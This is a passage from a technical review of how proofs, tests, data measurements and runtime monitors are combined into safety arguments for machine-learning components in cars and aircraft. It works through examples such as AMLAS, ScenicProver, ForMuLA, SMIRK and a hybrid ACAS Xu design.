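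A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs may not detect errors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) labelled each image by whether a detector, YOLOv8, had missed anyone in it. They scored monitors by how often they ranked a randomly chosen image with a miss as more suspicious than one without, so guessing scores 50%. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs scored between 52% and 54% on ordinary photographs. People whom the detector misses are often partly hidden or in an unusual pose, and such images can be typical of the training data.

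Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of the detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and it scored 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Part of this gain may come from rejecting crowds, since the test images with people contain four on average and a single miss makes an image count as unsafe. Zimmermann and colleagues do not claim that the monitor improves the detector, because it leaves the detections unchanged. A person missed in a rejected image is safe only if the car responds to the alarm.

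The gain was smaller in conditions absent from the monitor's training data. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found in accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including drawings and paintings, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The monitor also runs a second large network on each image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this adds.

All of these monitors judge one image at a time. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for laser-scanner detectors that tracks the detector's internal values over several scans. The reasoning is that many failures develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist, so a sequence may give a warning that a single scan does not.

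Developers can count a monitor towards meeting the required failure rate if they can measure what share of failures it catches. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues assume about 200 failures in the test data, of which the monitor detects 85. At 99.99% confidence, this shows only that the monitor detects at least 30% of failures. The limit on the model's own failure rate then rises from 0.15% to about 0.21%.

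They advise against giving such credit to detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Testers can measure how often these detectors reject familiar inputs, but not how often they catch unfamiliar ones, because nobody has a representative sample of inputs outside the ODD. A satellite position check is different because engineers can estimate how often the car will leave Germany and how reliably the receiver will detect this.

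A monitor's false alarms limit how strongly the system can react. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car cannot brake for each one. If it waits for several alarms in a row, it brakes later when the danger is real. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor within the whole system. In simulation, testers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

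## Joining proofs, tests and data measurements in one safety argument

A developer who has proved a property for some inputs, tested the component on others and measured the data must still show what these results establish together. Developers usually do this with a safety case. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) explains how to build one for machine-learning components.

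### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains AMLAS with the example of a car's stop-sign detector. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that engineers fill in for their own component. The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with a claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, evidence at the bottom, and assumptions beside the claims that depend on them.

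| Stage | What the argument must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements on the model capture the intent of those on the component | Expert review, simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Data-centric metrics, records of collection and labelling |
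| 4. Learning | The developers' choices suit the requirements, and the model passes their internal tests | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data that its developers have not used | Tests, and proofs where they are possible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the requirements on the real hardware, in the real system | Integration tests, monitoring in use |

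The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It may report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, the engineers replace these requirements with a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. Paterson and colleagues state that engineers must show that meeting the threshold ensures the original requirements are met, but the threshold in this example does not ensure that. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, places it perfectly and never reports a false one scores 0.90 and still fails the 95% requirement. Tests and proofs in stage 5 would then check the model against the wrong threshold.

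The score must also hold in various levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for partly hidden or damaged signs. The listed levels form 1,728 combinations, and stage 3 requires data for every viable one. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers remove signs that are not used there. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few in the data.

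Proofs and tests form separate branches in stage 5. For tests, engineers must argue that the results are good enough, that the data suffice and that the test platform resembles the real one. For a proof, they must show that the mathematical model matches the network and its environment, and that the proved property represents the intent of the requirement. The tool DeepCert, for example, combines a network with a mathematical model of fog and finds the fog level at which the network's answers start to change. Engineers then need weather data to argue that fog stays below that level in normal operation.

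AMLAS verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, so the failure rate on these data does not directly give the failure rate on the road. AMLAS has no formula for combining a proof with a failure rate. Its argument patterns show where each piece of evidence belongs and what engineers must justify.

### Starting from the whole system or from a target

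AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given and records the assumption that they are right. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a two-step approach that begins with the system. Engineers first analyse and simulate the whole system, which shows, for example, that some misclassified objects never affect a control decision. They then study the component in detail and seek a statistical guarantee of the form

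$$\Pr(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta,$$

where err is the component's probability of error in operation, $\epsilon$ is the limit and $\delta$ is the remaining doubt.

Bensalem and colleagues think a network cannot provide this guarantee on its own, because failures are too easy to find. They therefore add a runtime monitor that groups the network's recorded internal values into boxes. The monitor accepts an output if the internal values for the new input fall into a box associated with correct behaviour. The guarantee depends on the error rate inside the boxes and on how often future inputs fall into any box. Bensalem and colleagues did not derive a single guarantee from these two quantities, but left that to future work.

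With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested statistical tools, it takes about 34,500 samples per box to estimate an upper limit within one percentage point of the observed error rate at 99.9% confidence. If a monitor has 200 boxes and each limit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 20%.

Kläs and colleagues instead start from a target failure probability, which engineers derive from the target for the whole system. Their argument has two branches. The first shows that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and careful design counts as evidence for this. The second shows that the failure probability is below the target, using only quantities that engineers can estimate: test results, label errors, use outside the ODD and the effect of monitors.

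In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a satellite position check detects 99% of the cases in which the car has left Germany. They assume that these cases make up half of all use outside the operational design domain (ODD). The check raises the failure rate allowed in testing from 0.21% to 0.25%. A label error rate of 0.1% then lowers it to 0.15%, so the label errors have a larger effect than the position check. Their formula has no term for proofs, and it leaves out decisions that they cannot express as numbers, such as the choice of model. AMLAS covers such decisions but has no comparable way to weigh one kind of evidence against another.

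### A combined bound

The illustrative figures below do not describe a real component. The calculation is like that of Kläs and colleagues, but adds a proved region.

| Inputs | Share of use | Bound on failures in this group | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the proved region | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| In the ODD, tested only | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.00039 |
| Outside the ODD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00100 |
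| All | 1.00 | | 0.00139 |

About 3,000 tests without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability at 95% confidence. The monitor misses 10% of inputs outside the operational design domain, and the calculation counts every miss as a failure. It also assumes the system responds safely to every alarm.

The monitor's misses account for 72% of the total. A proof for every input inside the ODD would lower the total only to 0.001, whereas halving the monitor's miss rate would lower it to 0.00089.

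The shares of use come from data measurements, and they may be wrong. If 5% of inputs really fall outside the ODD and only 56% in the proved region, the total is

$$0.56 \times 0 + 0.39 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.00539,$$

or almost four times as much, although the proof and the tests are as good as before.

A much smaller error would cancel the benefit of the proof. Without the proof, the same bound of 0.001 would apply to everything inside the ODD and the total would be 0.00199, so the proof lowers the total by 0.0006. That reduction disappears if 1.6% of inputs fall outside the ODD instead of 1%. A sample of 1,000 independent recorded inputs with ten outside the ODD could not rule this out, because the 95% upper bound on the share outside is about 1.7%.

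The monitor's miss rate is also hard to justify unless the monitor checks something as simple as the car's position. If we assume the monitor catches nothing, the total rises to 0.0104.

Each estimate also has its own confidence level. If the test bound, the monitor's miss rate and the shares of use each hold with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 15%, so the total holds with only 85% confidence. For 95% confidence in the total, each estimate needs about 98.3%, which raises the number of clean tests required from 3,000 to about 4,100. Kläs and colleagues combine a failure rate and a detection rate, each at 99.99% confidence, and state 99.99% for the result, although the two estimates strictly support only 99.98%.

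The proof has no sampling error, but it contributes zero to the total only if the specification rules out every unsafe output in the proved region. Suppose the proved property permits an unsafe output for 1% of the inputs in that region. This adds 0.006 and brings the total to 0.0074. Checking the proof again would not reveal the mistake, because the proof is correct for the property as written.

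A share of 0.60 is plausible only for a component with few inputs, such as a collision-avoidance network. For a vision network with robustness proofs around stored images, the share would be close to zero, because a camera will almost never produce an image close enough to a stored one for the proofs to cover it.

### A proved rule for mixing proofs and tests

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that automates this kind of calculation. Engineers write a contract for each part of a system, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. They can support a contract with simulated tests, with a proof in Lean 4 (a program that checks mathematical proofs) or with a stated assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification. Suppose one piece of evidence applies when condition $A$ holds and another applies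 when it does not. If they support probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the guarantee holds, the combined bound is

$$p = p_1 \Pr(A) + p_2\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(A)\bigr).$$

Confidence in the combined claim is the product of the two confidence levels. Vin and colleagues proved this rule under the explicit assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent.

When one of the pieces is a proof, the tool does not need a separate estimate of $\Pr(A)$. It draws random situations, counts those the proof covers as passed, and simulates only the others. If a proof covers 60% of situations, 3,000 simulations are enough to assess 7,500 situations, and if none of them fails, the failure bound drops from 0.001 to 0.0004. But the tool draws the situations from a distribution that the engineers wrote, and if that distribution differs from real use, the combined bound is wrong in the same way as before.

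They tried the tool on an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's specification holds if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's holds if there is no rain or snow. When both hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because the median of three values lies within the range of any two of them. This argument covered 35% of situations. After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the sensor specifications, this lower bound was 91.55%. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the specifications gave a better bound than eight hours without them.

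The result also assumes a 99% probability that the brakes slow the car as specified. When several parts must all work, the tool adds their failure bounds, so more perception testing could not raise the overall figure above 99%.

A second example is a drone flying along a wall, where proofs and assumptions covered 53% of situations. After eight hours, the failure bound was 0.19% instead of 0.39%. Claude Code wrote the proofs for this example in a few minutes, while the handwritten proofs for the braking system took much longer. Lean would have rejected an invalid proof, but it cannot check whether the contract matches what the engineers need.

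Both examples give more evidence for the method than for the safety of any machine-learning component. The braking example simulates the camera's distance estimates by adding random noise to the true distance, without a neural network, and the drone example simulates position estimates in a similar way.

### How the methods can direct one another

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can run it in a simulation of the whole system. If it causes a dangerous failure, such as a car crash, they keep it as a permanent test and collect more data like it. If nothing dangerous happens, the property being checked may be stricter than the safety requirement. If the input could never occur, the specification covers too wide a set of inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed test can also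 expose a false assumption behind a proof, and that formal analysis can identify the boundaries near which tests are most useful.

Engineers can also use tests to set a monitor's threshold. A formal specification rarely determines how uncertain a detector may be before the car should slow down, but tests close to known failures can show where behaviour becomes unsafe. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is still an empirical estimate, even if engineers have proved the monitor's logic correct.

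Developers can use coverage gaps to decide which data to collect next. Herd and colleagues suggest also using the model's failure record in each situation. If performance is poor and the estimate of it is certain, developers should improve the model. If performance looks adequate but the estimate is uncertain, they should test more before deployment. Herd and colleagues place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but their detector missed most of the people in those conditions, so developers need a better model as well as more data.

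Experience with a system in use can require revisiting even the first stage of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could give a correct diagnosis but mark the tissue map incompletely. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis.

Such feedback improves the component but invalidates some of the earlier evidence. After retraining, engineers must repeat the proofs, restart the count of clean tests and replace any verification data that guided the repair. Repeated attempts also raise the risk that an unsafe model passes by chance. If 20 successive unsafe models each have a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

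Contracts can reduce the repeated work. If a new detector meets the same contract as the old one, a proof about the braking controller remains valid.

### Evidence from a common source

Critics of combined arguments object that different kinds of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose a developer recorded all the driving data before electric scooters became common. Scooters then have a share of almost zero in the estimated operational profile, no category in the coverage metric, and no examples in the test set. All three results would look favourable because of the same gap in the data.

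*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on "multi-legged" arguments, which support one claim by several routes, to explain why diverse evidence may not give independent support. For example, if two routes each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong 1% of the time. If half of each route's 10% comes from possible flaws in a data set they share, both are wrong more than 5% of the time.

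AMLAS requires the verification data to be kept from the developers, which prevents a model from memorising the answers. This does not help with scooters if the development and verification data come from the same recordings. It is more useful to choose evidence with different weaknesses, such as recordings from another fleet or a physical analysis of braking distances that uses no images. Engineers can also list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and look for any that appear more than once. ScenicProver does part of this by recording which proofs, tests and assumptions support each conclusion.

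The combined bound needs a different remedy, because all its parts must hold. Adding up the chances of error, as in the calculation of 85% confidence, is valid even if the errors are related, but it covers only random sampling errors. If the ODD description is wrong, the shares of use, the choice of tests and the monitor's rules may all be wrong as a result, and no confidence level accounts for that.

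### Numbers that look too exact

Most of the total of 0.00139 comes from an estimated share of use and an estimated miss rate, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting three digits. If the outside share is between 0.5% and 5%, and the difference is taken from the proved region, the total would lie between 0.0009 and 0.0054.

Herd and colleagues give an extreme example of too little data. Their test set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count gives a detection rate of 0%. Their method gives 33%, almost entirely because of its neutral starting assumption. It also gives an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the only informative figure of the three.

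Kläs and colleagues reply to such doubts that leaving a weakness out of the calculation can make a system look safer than it is. Mentioning label errors only in words, for example, effectively treats them as harmless. The calculation also shows which estimate needs more work, as it did for the monitor. Both points are sound, but they support using the calculation to find weak assumptions more than they support relying on its total. Zheng and colleagues similarly write that proofs, statistics and field observations differ in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score".

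### From component claims to system safety

Engineers have long used fault trees to identify which combinations of component failures could cause an accident, and to calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of those failures. Dong and colleagues use this method to break a whole system's safety target down into targets for its machine-learning components.

The calculation can be badly wrong when failures coincide. Suppose a car overlooks a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million encounters. Now suppose each sensor fails only in fog, which is present in 1% of encounters, and then misses one pedestrian in ten, independently of the other sensor. Each still fails once in 1,000 encounters overall, but both now fail together once in 10,000,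 a hundred times as often.

Bensalem and colleagues accept an overall failure rate for a perception component only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise they recommend a guarantee for the particular input. CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, is a compromise between these approaches because it makes a separate estimate for each situation. In principle, the estimate for a detector could become an assumption in the contract of the planner that uses it, but Herd and colleagues tested only single components and left combining several to future work. They also note that safety cases in industry normally combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

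Accidents can also happen when every component meets its own requirement. A detector may report a pedestrian 0.3 seconds after the image was taken, within its permitted delay, while the planner is designed for immediate reports. At 70 km/h the car travels almost six metres in that time. Component tests would not reveal the mismatch, but a test of the whole system or a contract that includes timing could.

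Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call this general problem a "decomposition mismatch" in *Beyond Component Testing*. They study agentic AI systems, which plan and use tools over many steps, and argue that failures in these systems often arise from interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users. They reviewed 262 papers, but the five mismatches they describe are their own framework. The review counts publications by topic and does not measure how often such failures occur.

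Joining proofs, tests and data measurements in one safety argument was still an open problem in October 2026, when Zheng and colleagues published their agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models. They write that no single form of current evidence, such as robustness measurements, test results or proofs about restricted models, automatically implies that the complete system is safe. They call for a theory of contracts that works when perception is only probably correct, ways to carry uncertainty from one component to the next, and rules on what engineers must re-examine after replacing a model.

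For now, they advise against designs whose safety depends on trusting the foundation model. The model should instead produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects and their positions, which other software can check. A monitor checks whether the conditions for safe operation still hold, and a simpler controller with proved properties takes over if they do not. This design shifts much of what must be proved to components small enough to verify.

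The safety argument still depends on perception. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the description omits a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct about a scene that does not exist. A monitor that reads only the same description would not detect the omission, so the simpler controller would not take over. To catch this failure, engineers need a separate source of information, such as a radar that detects the obstacle independently, and they must then show that the radar and the camera do not fail together.

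## Projects that combined the methods

Few published projects have applied proofs, tests and data measurements to the same component. One is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which the aviation regulator EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace completed in April 2023.

### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

ForMuLA examined a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. A wrong estimate therefore cannot directly change how an aircraft flies, but one that is too high could keep a worn bearing in service.

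The network reads a window of recent condition indicators, which are figures such as vibration level that engineers calculate from sensor signals. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the requirements on such an estimator into properties that a verifier can check. One is stability, which means that a small change in the indicators must not change the estimate much. In simplified form, for a recorded window $x_0$,

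$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \delta.$$

Another property is monotonicity, which means that if an indicator of wear grows faster over the window, the estimated life must not go up. Collins also contributed the problem to VNN-COMP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the monotonicity properties there cover shifts of 5% to 20%. The competition version adds if-then properties, which require the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Without these, a network that outputs "500 hours" for every bearing would pass, since a constant is both stable and monotonic.

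The requirements should hold for every possible window, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points of the test data. The proofs therefore have the same gaps as the test set. For example, if no recorded bearing wore out suddenly, the proofs don't cover sudden wear. The researchers left it to future work to show that this substitution is adequate and to bound the error it introduces.

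Their method combines abstract interpretation with simulations that search for a counterexample. A property that neither step settles remains open.

To check its data, ForMuLA tested whether the durations of each flight regime (a phase such as climb or cruise) followed the normal distribution that the ODD prescribed. The project used the chi-squared test and three other goodness-of-fit tests. Stefani and colleagues, who later proposed measuring the size of a mismatch instead, report that these tests could reject data that visibly matched the target. A different significance level could change the result, but the developers would then have to justify their choice.

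Small samples explain part of the problem. Suppose durations are divided into six bins, and the target predicts an average of half a flight in the last one. If three flights fall in that bin, it alone adds $(3 - 0.5)^2 / 0.5 = 12.5$ to the chi-squared statistic, which is more than the 11.1 that a test at the 5% level allows for all six bins. A chart of the data would still look right. Testing many regimes also makes false rejections more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level, good data fail at least one 26% of the time.

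ForMuLA gathered evidence from proofs, tests and measurements of data, but it checked whether the data were representative in only one simple feature. EASA also concluded that the proof tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### A complete safety case for a simulated car

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency-braking system, has a much fuller safety argument than the bearing estimator but no proof about its network. Researchers from RISE (a Swedish research institute), Lund University and four engineering companies published the argument, which follows AMLAS, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

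The hazards are missing a pedestrian and braking for a false detection. The developers addressed them by setting requirements on the data and running tests in a simulator. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 independent images with no false detection would support the limit of 0.1% per image, and about 300 independent five-image sequences without a violation would support the requirement that 99% of sequences contain at most one miss. A simulator can produce that many quickly.

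Those rates are harder to interpret for a real road. At ten images per second, a false-detection rate of 0.1% would produce one false detection every 100 seconds if the radar constantly reported an approaching object. In practice the radar does so only occasionally, so the rate of false braking depends on how often traffic cones, signs and rubbish bins trigger it. A simulated country road can't show how often that happens on real roads, because its developers decide how many of these objects it contains.

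The need for evidence shaped SMIRK's design before any testing. Its very narrow operational design domain made a complete safety argument possible, but almost every real journey would go outside it.

### Letting a proof decide when the network may act

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used proof as part of the design. They wanted to replace the large advisory tables of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu with small neural networks. However, a network could give a different advisory from the table and turn the aircraft towards an intruder. In their hybrid system, a network handles the situations in which it provably behaves like the table, and a stored extract of the table, called the safety net, handles the rest.

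They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. For each box $l$, the network $NN$ must satisfy

$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{LUT}(l),$$

where $LUT$ is the lookup table. Every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box must also be one that the table gives at some corner. A check module looks up the current box once the system is running and switches to the safety net if the network failed there.

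To keep the problem manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can return "unknown", for about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had not settled. Most of the hard boxes lay where the system orders the aircraft to turn.

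Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, so dividing the published memory sizes by 24 gives the number of failed boxes. The failed boxes for the original networks of Katz and colleagues took up 974 kB, which is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. Two newly trained designs needed only about 4 kB each, or roughly 170 boxes. Damour and colleagues trained the new networks on the whole table and deliberately let them overfit, because the aim was to reproduce known answers. The training data therefore contain every point of the specification, and only the networks' behavior between those points is in doubt.

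The fixed speeds limit the result considerably. Damour and colleagues argue that slower aircraft mostly get the same advisories, but this does not prove the result for other speeds. If both speeds could vary, the space would have about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as with fixed speeds. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years. If the same share of boxes failed, storing them would take about 0.8 GB, a fifth of the 4 GB that the full tables need. Merging neighbouring boxes would reduce this figure, but the analysis would have to be run to find out by how much.

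The property is also lenient where the table's advisory changes. If the table lists "strong left" at one corner of a box and "strong right" at another, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside the box. About 13% of the boxes have corners with different advisories.

Even if a network matched the table exactly at each moment, the sequence of advisories would still need checking. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the early networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found the combination unsafe. Damour and colleagues built simulation tests that compare encounters under the hybrid design with encounters under the real table, and left analysing all reachable states to later work. Their certification argument has 120 elements, including "defeaters", stated reasons why a conclusion might be false. Pagetti (2023)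 reported that the project was still working on proofs, the safety net and the implementation.

### A backup that does not depend on a table

Most components have no table to fall back on. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a plan for avoiding an intruding aircraft. A separate program predicts where both aircraft would go under each plan, then selects a plan.

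The demonstration included different encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. The defective network, a case of fault injection, tests the program that chooses between the plans. A good result in that test depends on predicting the intruder's path correctly, but not on the network being safe.

Engineers from Collins and Boeing analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. They found that the network always turned away, as expected, when the aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

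This network was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error in a simulator instead of labelled examples. This makes it harder to check whether the data is complete, because the situations the network encountered depended on its own actions during training. Cofer lists coverage of the input space as an open question.

### Looking for weak spots with data metrics

Verifiers can find a failure to turn away because "turn away" can be defined in numbers. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) deals with camera images and starts from measurements of the test data instead. Its method borrows from software testing the idea that a good test is likely to expose a defect. Testers choose a data metric, add data until the metric reaches its target, and measure the model's performance on the added data. If performance drops, the new data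 have exposed a weakness. The testers then repeat the process with another metric.

Sahu and Carlan combined the methods to assess a model that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car and one that marks the track in pictures taken from a train. The hazard for the car is that it might drive past a stop sign. The stop-sign model missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original test set, a public collection of German traffic signs. That collection did not include snow as a labelled condition, so they added artificial snow to the pictures, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. Small adversarial changes made the model report a stop sign in 25.8% of pictures of other things.

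Test data can cover nearly every combination of labels and still omit conditions that affect a model's performance. The railway model's test data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather and not fog. The model's mean intersection over union fell from 57.7% to 43.9% with artificial fog in all the test images, and below 5% with random sensor noise. For each class, such as rail or sky, this score divides the number of pixels that the model and the annotations both assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, and then averages over the classes. The drop in fog therefore includes errors about vegetation and sky, and does not measure how often a train would misjudge its own track.

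A test that lowers a model's score is also not always useful. Sahu and Carlan generated synthetic images to fill in missing patterns of neuron activity, and the model missed 98.3% of the stop signs in them. If a person could not recognise the signs either, this result is not evidence about the model's safety. Sahu and Carlan accept that testers must check whether artificial inputs can occur within the ODD.

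Finally, they added a runtime monitor that rejects images that produce unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. Among the snowy images it accepted, the miss rate was 7.9%, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. They do not report how many snowy images the monitor rejected, but it must have been at least a quarter. Of 1,000 snowy stop signs, the model finds 674 and misses 326, so even a monitor that rejected only misses would have to reject 268 images to reach 7.9%. The car would have to do without the detector for the rejected images.

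Sahu and Carlan did not use proofs, arguing that proof methods worked only for networks of a few thousand neurons. Verifiers have since proved properties of much larger image classifiers, but those properties concern tiny pixel changes, and proving them would not have revealed the weakness in fog.

### From missed signs per thousand miles to a detector

Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign tests do not establish what miss rate would be acceptable. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works this out by starting at the vehicle level and working down. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published this example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800.

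The analysis begins with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance to get the permissible probability of missing one sign. They then work out how many video frames must show a detection for the car to respond, and how far away the sign must be for the car to stop without hard braking. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, as in the AMLAS example.

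Stating the requirement in frames instead of signs hides whether the missed frames are spread across many signs or concentrated on a few. Suppose a car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and sees each for the same number of frames. A detector that always finds 95 of them and never finds the other five just meets the requirement, but the car drives past five signs without stopping. A detector that misses one frame in 20 at random also just meets it, and will hardly ever miss a sign completely. Testers would have to count missed signs as well as missed frames to tell the two apart.

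The requirement on false detections is poorly worded. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This must mean that it correctly reports no sign in more than 99% of frames, but the literal wording would allow a false detection in 99% of them. Even under the intended reading, a component that processes ten frames per second would be allowed to report a false sign every ten seconds on average, so safety also depends on the software that combines detections over time.

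In the example, software in front of the network also rejects images that are too dark or too noisy, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state. This makes the evidence easier to obtain, because the developers need to show good detection only for images that pass the check, although the car must still cope with every rejection. Hawkins assumes that other work deals with hardware faults, and notes that the example does not address every requirement of the specification. The example illustrates how to build an argument for a detector and does not describe a product used on the road.

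### Trying out data methods on three aviation tasks

From 2022 to 2024, EASA's MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) tested methods that a company might use to get a component approved. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP Final Report*, describe three components:

- a program that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of no more than 10% wrong words;
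- a vision system that looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%;
- networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables, and should match them completely.

The first target would be a poor safety requirement. If errors were independent, a ten-word instruction would be error-free only 35% of the time. Counting wrong words also gives a missing "please" the same weight as a "left" that becomes "right".

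The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. It then tried academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. None of the methods or tools isolated even a few of the factors, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues call the information these methods provide "fuzzy" and say that it needs rigorous expert analysis, though they found few methods worth dismissing outright.

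They recommend starting from two sources, the operational design domain (ODD) and the trained model. Developers can use the ODD to specify the data in advance, then use the model's errors to find what those specifications left out. Sahu and Carlan took much the same approach when they tested for fog.

Some safety arguments use theoretical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data, and MLEAP also casts doubt on this kind of evidence. Some of these limits depend on norms, which measure the size of the network's weights. Galibert and colleagues warn that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with performance on new data, so a model with a better value can perform worse on that data.

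More recent work at the German Aerospace Center combines simulation and data measurements for the collision-avoidance systems HCAS and VCAS. Stefani and colleagues describe a loop in which developers first correct the distribution of each parameter and then fill in missing combinations of parameters. They chose this order because correcting the distributions adds data and so changes which combinations are present. But the second step can distort the distributions again if it adds too many rows. The VCAS data set had 1.97 million rows and 74,415 missing combinations. Adding one row for each missing combination would enlarge the data set by less than 4%, while adding ten would enlarge it by 38%. The loop does not include a proof about the networks.

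### Comparing the projects

| Component | Proof | Tests | Data evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing-life estimator (ForMuLA) | Stability and monotonicity around test points | Simulated search for violations | Goodness-of-fit tests on flight regimes |
| Pedestrian detector (SMIRK) | None for the network | Simulated scenarios | Requirements on the conditions to include |
| Hybrid ACAS Xu | Agreement with the table in each box | Simulated encounters, compared with the table | The complete table |
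| Stop-sign and railway models | None | Images with snow, fog and noise | Coverage of labels and neuron patterns |

Proof most clearly affected the design of the hybrid ACAS Xu, which uses the lookup table instead of the network in each box of inputs where the proof fails. Each failed proof adds a few bytes of memory. In most other components, engineers who find a counterexample must retrain the network and start again, as they would after Marabou found that the Boeing network did not turn.

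Data measurements changed what the testers examined. The missing fog label led Sahu and Carlan to a weakness hidden by 99.7% coverage. Their case studies do not include a repaired model, so they do not show whether finding gaps in this way makes a model safer. ForMuLA mainly influenced later research, since EASA used it as a starting point for MLEAP's work on robustness.

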